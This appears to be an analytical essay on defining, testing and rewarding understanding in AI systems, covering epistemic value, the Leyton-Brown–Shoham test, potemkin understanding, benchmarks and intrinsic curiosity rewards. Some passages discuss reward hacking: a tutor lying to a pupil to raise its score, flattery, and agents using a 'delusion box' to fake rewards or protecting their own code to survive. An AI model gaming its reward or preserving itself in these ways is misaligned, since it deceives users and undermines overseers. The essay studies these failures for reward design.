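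Kvanvig concludes that philosophers should study understanding, which he considers more valuable than knowledge. If seeing how truths fit together is valuable for its own sake, and not just as a means to believing them, the value of believing truths can't swamp its value. Carter and Duncan Pritchard add that understanding is an achievement, and several philosophers hold that achievements are valuable for their own sake. A visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower may know the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit, so this knowledge may not be the visitor's achievement.

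Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig's comparison is unfair. She argues that knowing a whole subject also requires seeing how its parts cohere, so understanding a subject may be no better than knowing it. Either way, a designer can give credit for seeing those connections. The appeal to achievement does not remove the need for weights, because its defenders accept that a trivial achievement may have very little value overall. Mastering the positions of 1,000 grains of sand would be a trivial achievement.

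Allan Hazlett doubts that true belief is valuable in the way these arguments assume. *Why no true Reliabilist should endorse Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, 2020) cites his 2013 book *A Luxury of the Understanding* against the claim that everybody has a practical reason to want true beliefs. Hazlett identifies a pattern of cases in which a false belief is better for a person than a true one. For instance, flattering illusions about oneself can protect self-esteem, ward off depression and help people cope. On his view, judging beliefs by their truth is a practice with its own standard, whose importance depends on how much people care about the truth in the case at hand. Ernest Sosa similarly compares inquiry to making coffee. People can judge coffee by how great it tastes without thinking that great-tasting coffee is valuable for its own sake.

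A designer can accept all this and still build a system that promotes understanding, provided she specifies who wants to understand what. Hazlett's cases suggest giving no weight to some questions, such as whether a man is as witty as he thinks, so that the system earns nothing by correcting him. The weight should not be negative, because that would reward the system for flattering him further.

### Buying many truths with one falsehood

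Any objective that adds up epistemic value also has to deal with trades in which one false belief leads to many true ones. Richard Fumerton, adapting a case from Roderick Firth, imagines an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. She lies too badly to pretend, but if she could bring herself to believe in God, she would get the money and use it to discover many important truths. She would end up with more true beliefs even if she is right that God doesn't exist. Berker expects most people to agree that her belief in God would still be unjustified.

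Berker argues that the case reveals a fault in every theory that bases what we should believe on what promotes the most epistemic value. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons, for example when it seems to let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to supply organs for five others. Berker says that these epistemic theories ignore the "separateness of propositions". He holds that whether someone should believe a claim doesn't depend on how believing it would affect her success with other claims. He allows that some trades between people are acceptable in ethics, but thinks that no trade between propositions is acceptable when judging a belief.

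Restricting the goal to important truths doesn't help, because the scientist's discoveries would be important. Replacing truth with understanding doesn't help either, because she could give up some coherence in her beliefs about religion and gain far more in her beliefs about science.

Counting only a person's present beliefs, and ignoring later discoveries, can still reward unreasonable beliefs. Berker gives the example of a paradox made of three plausible claims, exactly one of which is false. A person who can't find the false one, gives up and believes all three has two true beliefs and one false one. If each counts equally, she scores better than someone who sensibly suspends judgement. A larger penalty for false beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because a paradox with enough claims, only one of them false, gives the same result.

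Berker's critics defend *reliabilism*, which says that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, discuss a dying mathematician whose stubborn belief that he will recover helps him live long enough to prove a great theorem. They say that reliabilists judge his belief by the process that produced it, and judge that process only by the beliefs it produces directly. Ignoring one's doctors is an unreliable way to form beliefs about one's health, so his belief is unjustified even if it leads to the theorem. They argue that the restriction to direct products isn't arbitrary, because when someone spots a book on a shelf, we don't count the truths she later reads in it as evidence of good eyesight.

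Berker also imagines a person who concludes that every number he considers is "not prime". He is right about 75 of the numbers from 1 to 100, and his accuracy approaches 100% as the range grows. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept that even his belief that 7 is not prime could be justified, unless he knows facts about 7 that count against it. This is harder to believe than their verdict on the mathematician. The case should worry anyone who grades a system by average accuracy, because a tutor that taught this habit would do well on a test with few primes.

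By 2020, the two defenders, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, had become less comfortable with reliabilism. They argue that its rule against unreliable beliefs is hard to reconcile with the reason for adopting it, which is that true belief is good and people should promote it. On climate change, for example, many people on both sides believe what their political group believes, which is an unreliable way to find the truth. Experiments suggest that climate information is more persuasive to people who reject it when it appeals to their values or comes from experts they regard as their own. This may be the only practical way to persuade them. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn recommend a form of "epistemic utilitarianism", under which this method would be justified because it increases the total amount of true belief in society, though they do not claim to have fully defended the view.

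Epistemic utilitarianism also allows gains for some people to outweigh losses for others. Julia Driver imagines Conrad, whose beliefs are almost all false and whose arguments are so bad that everyone who hears them ends up believing the opposite. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn agree that Conrad is doing badly, but say he may have an epistemic obligation to carry on if the alternatives would leave the community with much less true belief. They add that moral objections could override this obligation.

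These arguments apply to a system that might plant one falsehood so that someone learns many truths. A tutor could tell a pupil, falsely, that tomorrow's exam will cover the whole textbook, and she might learn far more as a result. If the reward is a weighted sum of what she gets right, the lie can increase the reward. The defence of reliabilism does not rule out the lie, because reliabilism concerns only whether beliefs are justified, not what one agent may do to another's beliefs. A finite penalty does not rule it out either, since enough extra truths can always outweigh the penalty. An infinite penalty for each false belief the pupil forms would make it safest for the tutor to say nothing, because every lesson carries some risk of misunderstanding.

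A rule is better applied to the system's own statements. The designer can forbid the system to assert anything it believes is false, no matter how much doing so would raise the score, and still treat the pupil's honest mistakes as ordinary losses. The tutor could still teach the ideal gas law as long as it presented the law as a simplification. The rule would also allow the method in the climate example, which can rely entirely on true statements. But an objective based on understanding would give that method less credit than one based on true belief would, because someone who accepts a conclusion from a trusted member of her own group may still be unable to explain it. To protect people like Conrad, the designer can also set a minimum for each person, so that gains for others can't make up for leaving one person badly misinformed.

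### Facts that would change someone's mind

An AI system that never lies can still leave out the most important fact. *Understanding the important facts* (Armstrong, 2017), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a test for such omissions. Armstrong had sketched a way to reward an AI system for improving human understanding, but it also rewarded understanding of many variables that people don't care about. He wanted the system to make sure, for example, that people understood whether a future world contained free humans before it taught them about air pressure in Antarctica.

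Armstrong calls a statement *accuracy-increasing* if hearing it would improve a person's understanding. A person understands the important facts about a real or hypothetical world if no short accuracy-increasing statement would radically change her assessment of how good that world is. Suppose she approves of a world after hearing a long description of it, and the system then tells her that everybody there is under the influence of brain slugs. If she now strongly disapproves of that world, she had not understood the important facts, even if she knew many others.

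The test finds important facts without anyone listing weights, because the person's own values determine what would change her mind. The woman who plans to cross the bay may think the outing is a good idea. If learning that the water will cut off her route at three would make her cancel, she lacks an important fact, however much she knows about ripples and birds.

Armstrong recognises that true statements can also mislead. His revised test lets an assessment pass even if a short statement would radically change it, as long as further statements that increase accuracy would undo the change. For instance, a person alarmed by a mention of brain slugs might be reassured to learn that they are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup copies of their memories. Similarly, the walker might cancel on learning that eleven people have drowned on the route, then rightly change her mind back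 on learning that all of them crossed without a guide, more than a century ago. Her original verdict would then pass the test.

The repair also passes some verdicts that should fail. After the warning about three o'clock, the system could truthfully say that hundreds of people have crossed safely this month. If that reassures her, it undoes the change and her verdict passes, although the water will still cut her off. Armstrong requires the first statement to be short but sets no limit on the statements that reverse its effect, which gives a persuasive system many ways to reassure her. A designer could make the test stricter by letting a challenger answer each reassurance and accepting the verdict only if it stays the same once neither side has anything relevant to add.

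"Short" also needs a definition. "Brain slugs" takes two words only because English has them, and a danger without a name might take a page to describe. Treanor's complaint about sentences applies here too. A hundred small facts could together overturn a verdict even if none would alone. An evaluator can try only a sample of statements, so she should give independent challengers a fixed number of words and some time to search for the fact that would change the person's mind.

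## Testing understanding by questions

An examiner can ask only a few of the questions that make up a subject. She has to decide how well someone must do on the whole subject to count as understanding it, and how strongly a good result on a few questions supports the claim that they understand it. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define understanding in a way that covers both and applies equally to people and machines.

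### Passing grades and ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham start from the observation that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic or magnetism. They call this the scope, and describe it with four components:

- $Q$, a set of questions;
- $\Delta_Q$, a probability distribution over those questions, which says how likely the tester is to draw each one;
- $A$, a set of possible answers, which includes "I don't know";
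- $S(q,a)$, a score from 0 to 1 for giving answer $a$ to question $q$.

An answer that scores 0 is called *ridiculous*. "I don't know" can get any score, depending on the question. It's a terrible answer to "What is 1 + 1?" but a very good one to "Does P = NP?", a famous open problem in computer science.

The tester then chooses a passing grade, $PG$, and a limit on ridiculous answers, $RID$. A system that gives the answer $\mathrm{ans}(q)$ to each question understands the scope if and only if

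$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Delta_Q}\big[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))\big]\ge PG \quad\text{and}\quad P_{q\sim\Delta_Q}\big(S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))=0\big)\le RID.$$

The system's average score must reach a passing grade, and the chance that it gives a ridiculous answer to a random question must not exceed a limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a passing grade of about 0.7 and a limit below 0.001.

Suppose two systems answer questions about the tides, and "I don't know" scores 0.3. System A answers 95% of the questions perfectly and the rest ridiculously, for instance by blaming the tides on passing ships. System B answers 60% perfectly and admits ignorance on the rest. A averages 0.95 and B 0.72, but only B understands the tides under this definition. If "I don't know" scored 0.2 instead, B would average 0.68 and fail too.

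The limit is above zero because people who understand a subject still have occasional lapses, and because no finite test could distinguish a system that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that almost never does. A tester can set the limit by deciding how many questions the system should get through without a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the limit must be about 0.0005.

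### How many questions a tester needs

To be certain that a system meets the definition, a tester would have to ask every question in the scope. She can instead draw questions at random and accept a small chance of error. Suppose her limit is 0.001 and the system gives no ridiculous answers to $n$ questions. If its true rate were 0.001 or higher, the chance of such a clean record would be at most $0.999^n$. She can be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit once this chance falls below 5%:

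$$0.999^n<0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n>\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2.$$

She therefore needs 2,995 questions, or about 3,000. After 1,000 the chance would still be 37%.

Checking the average score takes far fewer questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that if a system averages 0.9 on 100 random questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average exceeds 0.81, well above a passing grade of 0.7.

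A test that allows no ridiculous answers also fails many systems that meet the definition. A system that gives one ridiculous answer in 2,000 questions is well within the limit, but has only a 22% chance of passing a 2,995-question test. To have a 95% chance, a system would have to give only about one ridiculous answer in 58,000 questions. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one ridiculous answer, she needs about 4,740 questions to be equally confident, and the first system's chance of passing rises to 31%.

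Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the stricter limit of about 0.0005 and recommend roughly 10,000 questions, too many for a school exam. They estimate that human marking costs $5 to $50 per answer. At $10 per answer, marking the test would cost $100,000, and the tester would have to pay again whenever the developer retrained the system.

### What an explanation is worth

Leyton-Brown and Shoham use explanations to shorten the test. A pupil who shows how she does long multiplication gives her teacher evidence about sums the teacher never set. They require an explanation to be a definite procedure for getting the answer, such as a program, an equation or a lookup in an authoritative table. If the tester knows which questions the procedure covers and how well it scores on them, she can credit the system for all of them and sample only from the rest.

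Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system supplies a correct procedure for multiplication. Ridiculous answers can now come only from the literature questions, so a rate below 0.002 on those keeps the overall rate below 0.001. The tester needs 1,497 literature answers with no ridiculous ones, instead of 2,995 from the original mixture. For estimating the average score, each literature question can replace up to four questions from that mixture.

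The table shows how many random questions a tester must ask to be 95% confident, if no answer is ridiculous and the procedures themselves never produce a ridiculous answer.

| Limit on ridiculous answers | No explanations | Procedures cover half the scope | Procedures cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 149 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,497 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 14,978 | 2,995 |

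These savings require that the system actually used the procedure it describes and that it reliably applies that procedure to every other question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that assuming reliability is optimistic.

They also show why a convincing explanation in words isn't enough. In November 2023 they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A started and ended before B ended, then asked whether B or C started first. Either could have started first, but ChatGPT set out its reasoning in neat steps and concluded that C must have started after B because C ended before B.

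A designer can make both assumptions safer by having the system write a program and then answer by running it. The tester can read the program, or run it herself on thousands of cases.

### Performance or inner workings

Leyton-Brown and Shoham intend their test to define understanding, not just detect it. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is nothing more than our idea of its practical effects. On this view, if two systems would answer every question equally well, either both understand or neither does. Sceptics reply that language models lack semantics or a model of the world. Leyton-Brown and Shoham find these requirements too vague to apply, and ask whether linking a system's words to a database of facts would give it semantics.

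Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, add that we already judge people this way. Teachers set exams and exercises rather than inspect pupils' brains. Even a test of knowledge shows only whether someone can answer correctly. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) also defends a functional definition, and imagines a chatbot that succeeds on every possible benchmark. It notes that chess was a stand-in for machine understanding for nearly 50 years before researchers moved on to harder tasks. A critic could say this shows that good performance was never what people meant by understanding, though a defender could reply that chess was too narrow a test.

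A more direct objection is that a lookup table could pass the test by storing a good answer to every question in the scope and retrieving the right one each time, even though it would seem to understand nothing. John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow a system that looks up its answers to count as understanding, and even accept lookup as an explanation when the table is authoritative. Their definition is most plausible for scopes too large to store in a table. A scope must also include natural rephrasings of its questions, which makes a table much harder to build. For a small scope such as capital cities, a table of about 200 entries would pass. Anyone who finds that absurd can say that naming capitals takes only knowledge, and choose a scope with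 questions about causes and new cases.

Other critics, including Christopher Potts and colleagues in 2021, have argued that examining a system's internal workings would be more conclusive than testing its behaviour, because behavioural tests are fallible and developers can tune systems to pass them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree that existing tests are the wrong ones, but reply that nobody has defined the internal criterion precisely enough to use it. They also hold that looking inside adds nothing to what the answers already show about understanding.

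This reply works better for the definition than for the test. The definition covers every question in the scope, but the tester sees answers to only some of them, so evidence about how the system works can help her predict the rest. If she finds that the system answers by matching each question to an old exam paper, she should expect it to fail on new questions, however high its score so far. The shorter test with explanations also depends on how the system works, because the tester has to believe that the system used the procedure it described. A designer can therefore define understanding by performance and still inspect the system's workings to test for it.

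### Why exams for people can mislead about models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that teachers can trust short exams because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

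An interpretation $f$ of a concept labels each relevant example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if her interpretation is $f^*$. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from $f^*$ elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts and nothing behind them. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

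Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. They used each concept's definition as its keystone, and the models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

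In two further tests, the models graded their own work. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. In the other, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Claude, for instance, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong. Since any disagreement means either the answer or the grade is wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues treat the rate of disagreement as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins.

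They doubled the error rate where guessing would give 50% accuracy, so that 1 means no better than chance. The table gives the overall results without this doubling.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits, after a correct definition | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example, after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example, after a correct definition | 0.40 | 40% |
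| Recognise its own example or non-example | 0.22 | about 11% |
| Agree with its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | about 31% |

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the numbers look worse than they are. The post overcorrects by halving the results for writing and editing as well as classification, though of these three tasks Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification results. Its better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but the examples don't show how often people who can recite the definition would fail.

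The post's author still takes the results as some evidence that the models generalised badly, and guesses that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time. The study also included a harder keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but passing it only modestly improved the models' chances of getting ten further questions right. The seven models were current in early 2025, so the rates do not describe the systems of late 2026. The results do give testers a reason not to assume that a model will answer other questions about a concept correctly just because it can define it.

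Models can also pass by using patterns that people wouldn't notice. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments by exploiting accidental correlations in the data. One remedy is to pair questions so that a shortcut can't get both right. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Maetschke, Martinez Iraola and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of visual understanding that asks the same question about two similar pictures for which the correct answers differ. A system that ignores the picture and gives the usual answer will get at least one wrong.

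### Benchmarks of scientific understanding

Barman and colleagues propose a benchmark that measures degrees of understanding with three kinds of question. *What-questions* ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. *Why-questions* ask for an explanation, such as why patient A recovered and patient B did not, or why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate. *What-if questions*, which Woodward ties to explanation, ask what would happen if something were different, such as how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke.

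A reviewer suggested that what-if questions would be enough, because anyone who can answer them should also be able to answer the other kinds of question. Barman and colleagues reply that a test made only of what-if questions would give zero both to someone who can explain a phenomenon but can't answer those questions and to someone who knows nothing about it. Their score is a weighted count of correct answers, and they leave the threshold open. They call on each scientific community to contribute questions to the benchmark instead of writing it themselves.

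Barman and colleagues also criticise a test from *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. In that test, a teacher, who may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher is said to understand the theory. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher may have a poor student, and that teacher and student may be indistinguishable because both are wrong. They would test the teacher separately and measure the student's improvement with different questions before and after the lesson.

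Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial subject, although most could pass on very narrow topics such as capital cities. Models have since scored much higher. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) reports that, in one area of high-school physical science, the average share of correct answers was 0.99 for recall questions, 0.93 for application questions and 0.91 for conceptual questions. The benchmark flags 90% of the recall questions in that area as trivial, 66% of the application questions and 70% of the conceptual ones.

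These averages are well above a passing grade of 0.7, so the 2024 verdict is out of date as a description of average scores. They do not show whether ridiculous answers are rare enough, because a wrong answer need not be ridiculous and each group has only about 30 questions. Even if a model gave no ridiculous answers to 30 questions, this would show with 95% confidence only that its rate of ridiculous answers is below about 10%. School-science results therefore cannot establish whether models now meet the full definition.

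High scores are also weak evidence when a model may have seen similar questions in training. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by setting questions in three imaginary worlds of increasing difficulty, where the laws of physics differ from ours. A model that recites textbook physics will get these wrong. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages. These proved difficult for models that do well on standard tests, including Llama-3-70B, which had scored 93% on a benchmark of hard grade-school science questions. The study nonetheless argues that the models do more than repeat patterns of words.

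The way a problem is presented can also affect the result. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models the same problems in formal terms and in a scientific framing. Claude Opus 4.8 found the target answer to all of the formal problems, Claude Sonnet 5 to 92% of them, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to 73%. The scientific framing affected the Claude models more than the GPT models, so a model that solved the formal version of a problem could still fail the scientific version.

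*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found a similar gap in tests of whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models that had effectively solved one popular family of these tests were less accurate than specialised systems on certain pronouns from real texts. Someone who had seen only the popular tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

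### Choosing the scope and the scorer

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition takes the scope as given, but two designers who both want a system to "understand the tides" may write very different questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham warn that a tester may leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask, though they suspect that a system without common sense would eventually fail the harder questions anyway. That assumption is risky because current models have uneven abilities, so the scope should include easy questions too.

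The designer sets the probabilities $\Delta_Q$ to reflect the weights she has chosen for different truths. If whether the tide will cut off a walker has a weight of 0.9, nine in ten sampled questions will be about that. Low weights are dangerous for rare emergencies. If questions about quicksand make up one in 10,000, a system could give ridiculous answers to all of them and stay well below a limit of 0.001. The designer should give such questions more weight or a separate test with its own limit.

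The evaluator also has to choose who or what scores the answers. That is easy for arithmetic but hard for what-if questions with no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses a separate marking guide for each of these questions. The guide requires an answer to respect the imagined change, cover the main causes, follow the consequences and deal with uncertainty. It doesn't prescribe a conclusion, so two answers can reach different conclusions and both score well.

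Some answers are too difficult for the marker to check unaided. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), one participant criticises an answer to a mathematics question, another defends it, and a judge decides whether the criticism holds. The judge can also rule that the fault is real but minor, or that the debate hasn't settled the matter. Judging the debate is a smaller task than checking a whole proof, but a persuasive participant might still win with a bad argument.

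Because the limit on ridiculous answers is so low, even a careful marker's mistakes can decide the result. If a system never gives a ridiculous answer but the marker wrongly calls one answer in 1,000 ridiculous, the system has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 questions with no answer marked ridiculous. If the marker instead misses half of the ridiculous answers, the tester needs about 6,000 questions to reach the same confidence. A second marker can quickly recheck every answer the first calls ridiculous, because there should be few of them. Finding the ridiculous answers that the first marker missed requires rechecking a random sample of the rest.

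## Rewarding a system for its own understanding

An exam can show whether an AI system understands a subject, but somebody has to write and mark it. A system that explores on its own may reach subjects that have no exam. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that turn a system's own experience into a reward. They call such a reward *intrinsic*, because it doesn't depend on completing a task somebody else has set.

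Three simple cases help to compare the formulas:

- *Noise.* The system watches 1,000 tosses of a coin that it knows is fair.
- *A long list of facts.* It reads a phone book of 1,000 ten-digit numbers in which every digit is equally likely.
- *A short law with many consequences.* It studies a picture made of 1,000 rows of 64 black or white cells. A fixed rule sets the colour of each cell from three cells in the row above, the one directly overhead and its two neighbours. The system knows the first row but not the rule.

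In an elementary cellular automaton, a rule assigns a colour to each of the eight patterns that three black or white cells can form, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules. Some produce plain stripes, some produce what looks like static, and a few produce shapes that travel and collide. A formula for understanding should give the most reward for learning the rule and none for learning noise.

### Surprise and the noisy television

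The simplest formula rewards surprise. If a system assigned probability $p$ to an event that then happens, its reward is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is zero if $p = 1$ and one bit if $p = 1/2$. This should push the system away from events it already predicts well.

However, nobody can learn to predict a fair coin, so a system earns another bit for every toss, indefinitely. Researchers used to illustrate this problem with an imaginary television that shows random channels. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a virtual maze and gave agents that sought out prediction errors an extra action, which changed the channel at random. The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly than they did without the television, although some got there consistently after a long enough run. Burda and colleagues add that an orderly process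 can cause the same problem, because it looks just as unpredictable to a poor learner or to one that sees only part of it.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the reward for prediction error and the problem of agents getting stuck watching static to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The first solution was to reward only errors that shrink over time, since errors in predicting static never do. Later researchers tried rewarding surprise only about things that the agent's actions affect, but this fails if the agent can change the channel with a remote control. Others rewarded agents for going to places they had rarely visited. This works in small grid worlds, but counting visits is impractical where almost every view is new.

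*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested a method that was supposed to have solved the problem. The agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. The television produced the highest curiosity rewards, even after the study added a memory of past surprises to make repeated ones less rewarding. But the agent with the memory was less distracted, and it was the only curious agent tested that outperformed one with no curiosity reward.

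### Information gain

Information gain rewards a change in what the system believes. The system keeps a list of rival hypotheses and a probability for each. Its uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The expected information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

Suppose a system considers hypotheses A and B equally likely, so its entropy is 1 bit. An instrument reads "high" with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Whichever reading appears, the system will then be 90% sure of one hypothesis, and its entropy will be

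$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\text{ bits}.$$

The expected gain is about 0.53 bits. A fair coin toss is equally likely to come up heads under A and B, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged and the gain is zero.

A reward for surprise treats the instrument and the coin alike. The system expects the instrument's two readings to be equally likely, as it does heads and tails, so it earns one bit for observing either the instrument or the coin. With the instrument, 0.53 of that bit is information about A and B and 0.47 is noise.

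The gain also shrinks as the system learns. A second reading yields about 0.21 bits on average, and all the readings together can't yield more than the 1 bit the system lacked at the start. Coin tosses can be informative too. If the system thinks every possible bias is equally likely, the first toss yields about 0.28 bits of information about the bias.

Other rewards for changing beliefs can favour learning less. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a choice between learning four random bits at once and learning only three of them, one at a time. Information gain gives 4 for learning all four bits and 3 for learning three. Another reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities. It gives 1.875 for learning four bits at once, but 1 for each bit learned separately, or 3 in total, so a system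 that maximises this reward will choose to learn only three.

Rewarding information gain solves the problem of noise but not the problem of the phone book. Memorizing each number yields about 33 bits, and memorizing the whole book yields about 33,000. Finding the right rule among 256 yields 8 bits, so the system gets over 4,000 times as much reward for memorizing the phone book as for finding the rule.

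### Agents that seek only knowledge

Laurent Orseau, later with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, studied what an ideal agent would do if knowledge were its only goal. The agent considers every world that a computer program could simulate and plans ahead to learn as much as it can. Nobody can build one, because it would need unlimited computing power, but the mathematics can be used to work out which behaviour the goal itself rewards.

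Orseau's *entropy-seeking* agent maximises expected surprise, while the *information-seeking* agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter maximises expected information gain. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the two goals coincide in deterministic environments, where every surprise rules out some hypotheses about the environment. In stochastic environments, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

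*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports a proof that both agents are *strongly asymptotically optimal* in all computable worlds without chance. This means that in the long run, they pursue their goals about as well as an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Unlike other agents, they also never have to choose between exploring and collecting a reward for something else.

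Viteri and colleagues describe a further theorem by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, which states that under certain conditions the information-seeking agent learns to predict what would follow from actions it doesn't take. This is close to answering the what-if questions that Woodward ties to explanation. However, the theorem covers only actions still open to the agent, not opportunities it has already missed.

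To show why missed opportunities matter, Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine and learn at once whether the alarm will ever ring, or it can switch on a display of partly random digits and colours. Agents that maximise surprise choose the display.

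An information-seeking agent inspects the machine if it has a deadline or values early information more than late information. If it adds up all the information it will ever receive, the options tie at 2 bits, because an agent that waits forever becomes almost certain even without inspecting. But at any moment before the alarm rings, an agent that skipped the inspection can't tell whether it will ring later or never. A designer who wants answers within a human lifetime should therefore set a deadline or discount later information.

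Viteri and colleagues prove that such ties can't happen when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Gathering strictly better evidence then always yields more information. They also define a score with this property for any set of possible worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in every case.

### The delusion box

All these rewards depend on what the agent observes, and a capable agent might be able to falsify its observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this by comparing four ideal agents that have access to an imaginary *delusion box*, a program that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. The agent writes the program, so it can let observations through unchanged or replace them with anything.

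| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon observing that it has reached a goal | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
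| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it rules out, weighted by their initial probability | Keeps observing the real world |

The reinforcement-learning agent needs some confidence that the box exists before it will use it. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box by the time it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing. This threshold is about 67% for an agent that expects 0.5 and 91% for one that expects 0.9.

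The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. It wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing about the world from the box's output. Only real observations can rule out more possible worlds.

Ring and Orseau support this result with "arguments" rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows the true world when it plans, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. The argument also assumes that the possible worlds contain no chance and that the agent seeks entropy. If the box could show random static, such an agent might watch it as it would a noisy television, so in a world with chance a designer would need to reward information gain instead.

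Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it can collect the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, and becomes "somewhat more timorous", but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

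They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead recommends avoiding the box by defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its raw inputs. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. If Hibbard is right, the delusion box is a reason to define goals in terms of the world, but it doesn't favour knowledge over other goals defined that way.

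### Compression progress and logical depth

Information gain favours the phone book because it counts every bit equally, whatever else that bit helps to explain. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes rewarding a system for finding a shorter description of what it has already observed. The system stores its history in compressed form, and when it discovers a regularity that lets it compress that history further, its reward is the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber thinks this drive also explains curiosity in infants, mathematicians, artists and comedians.

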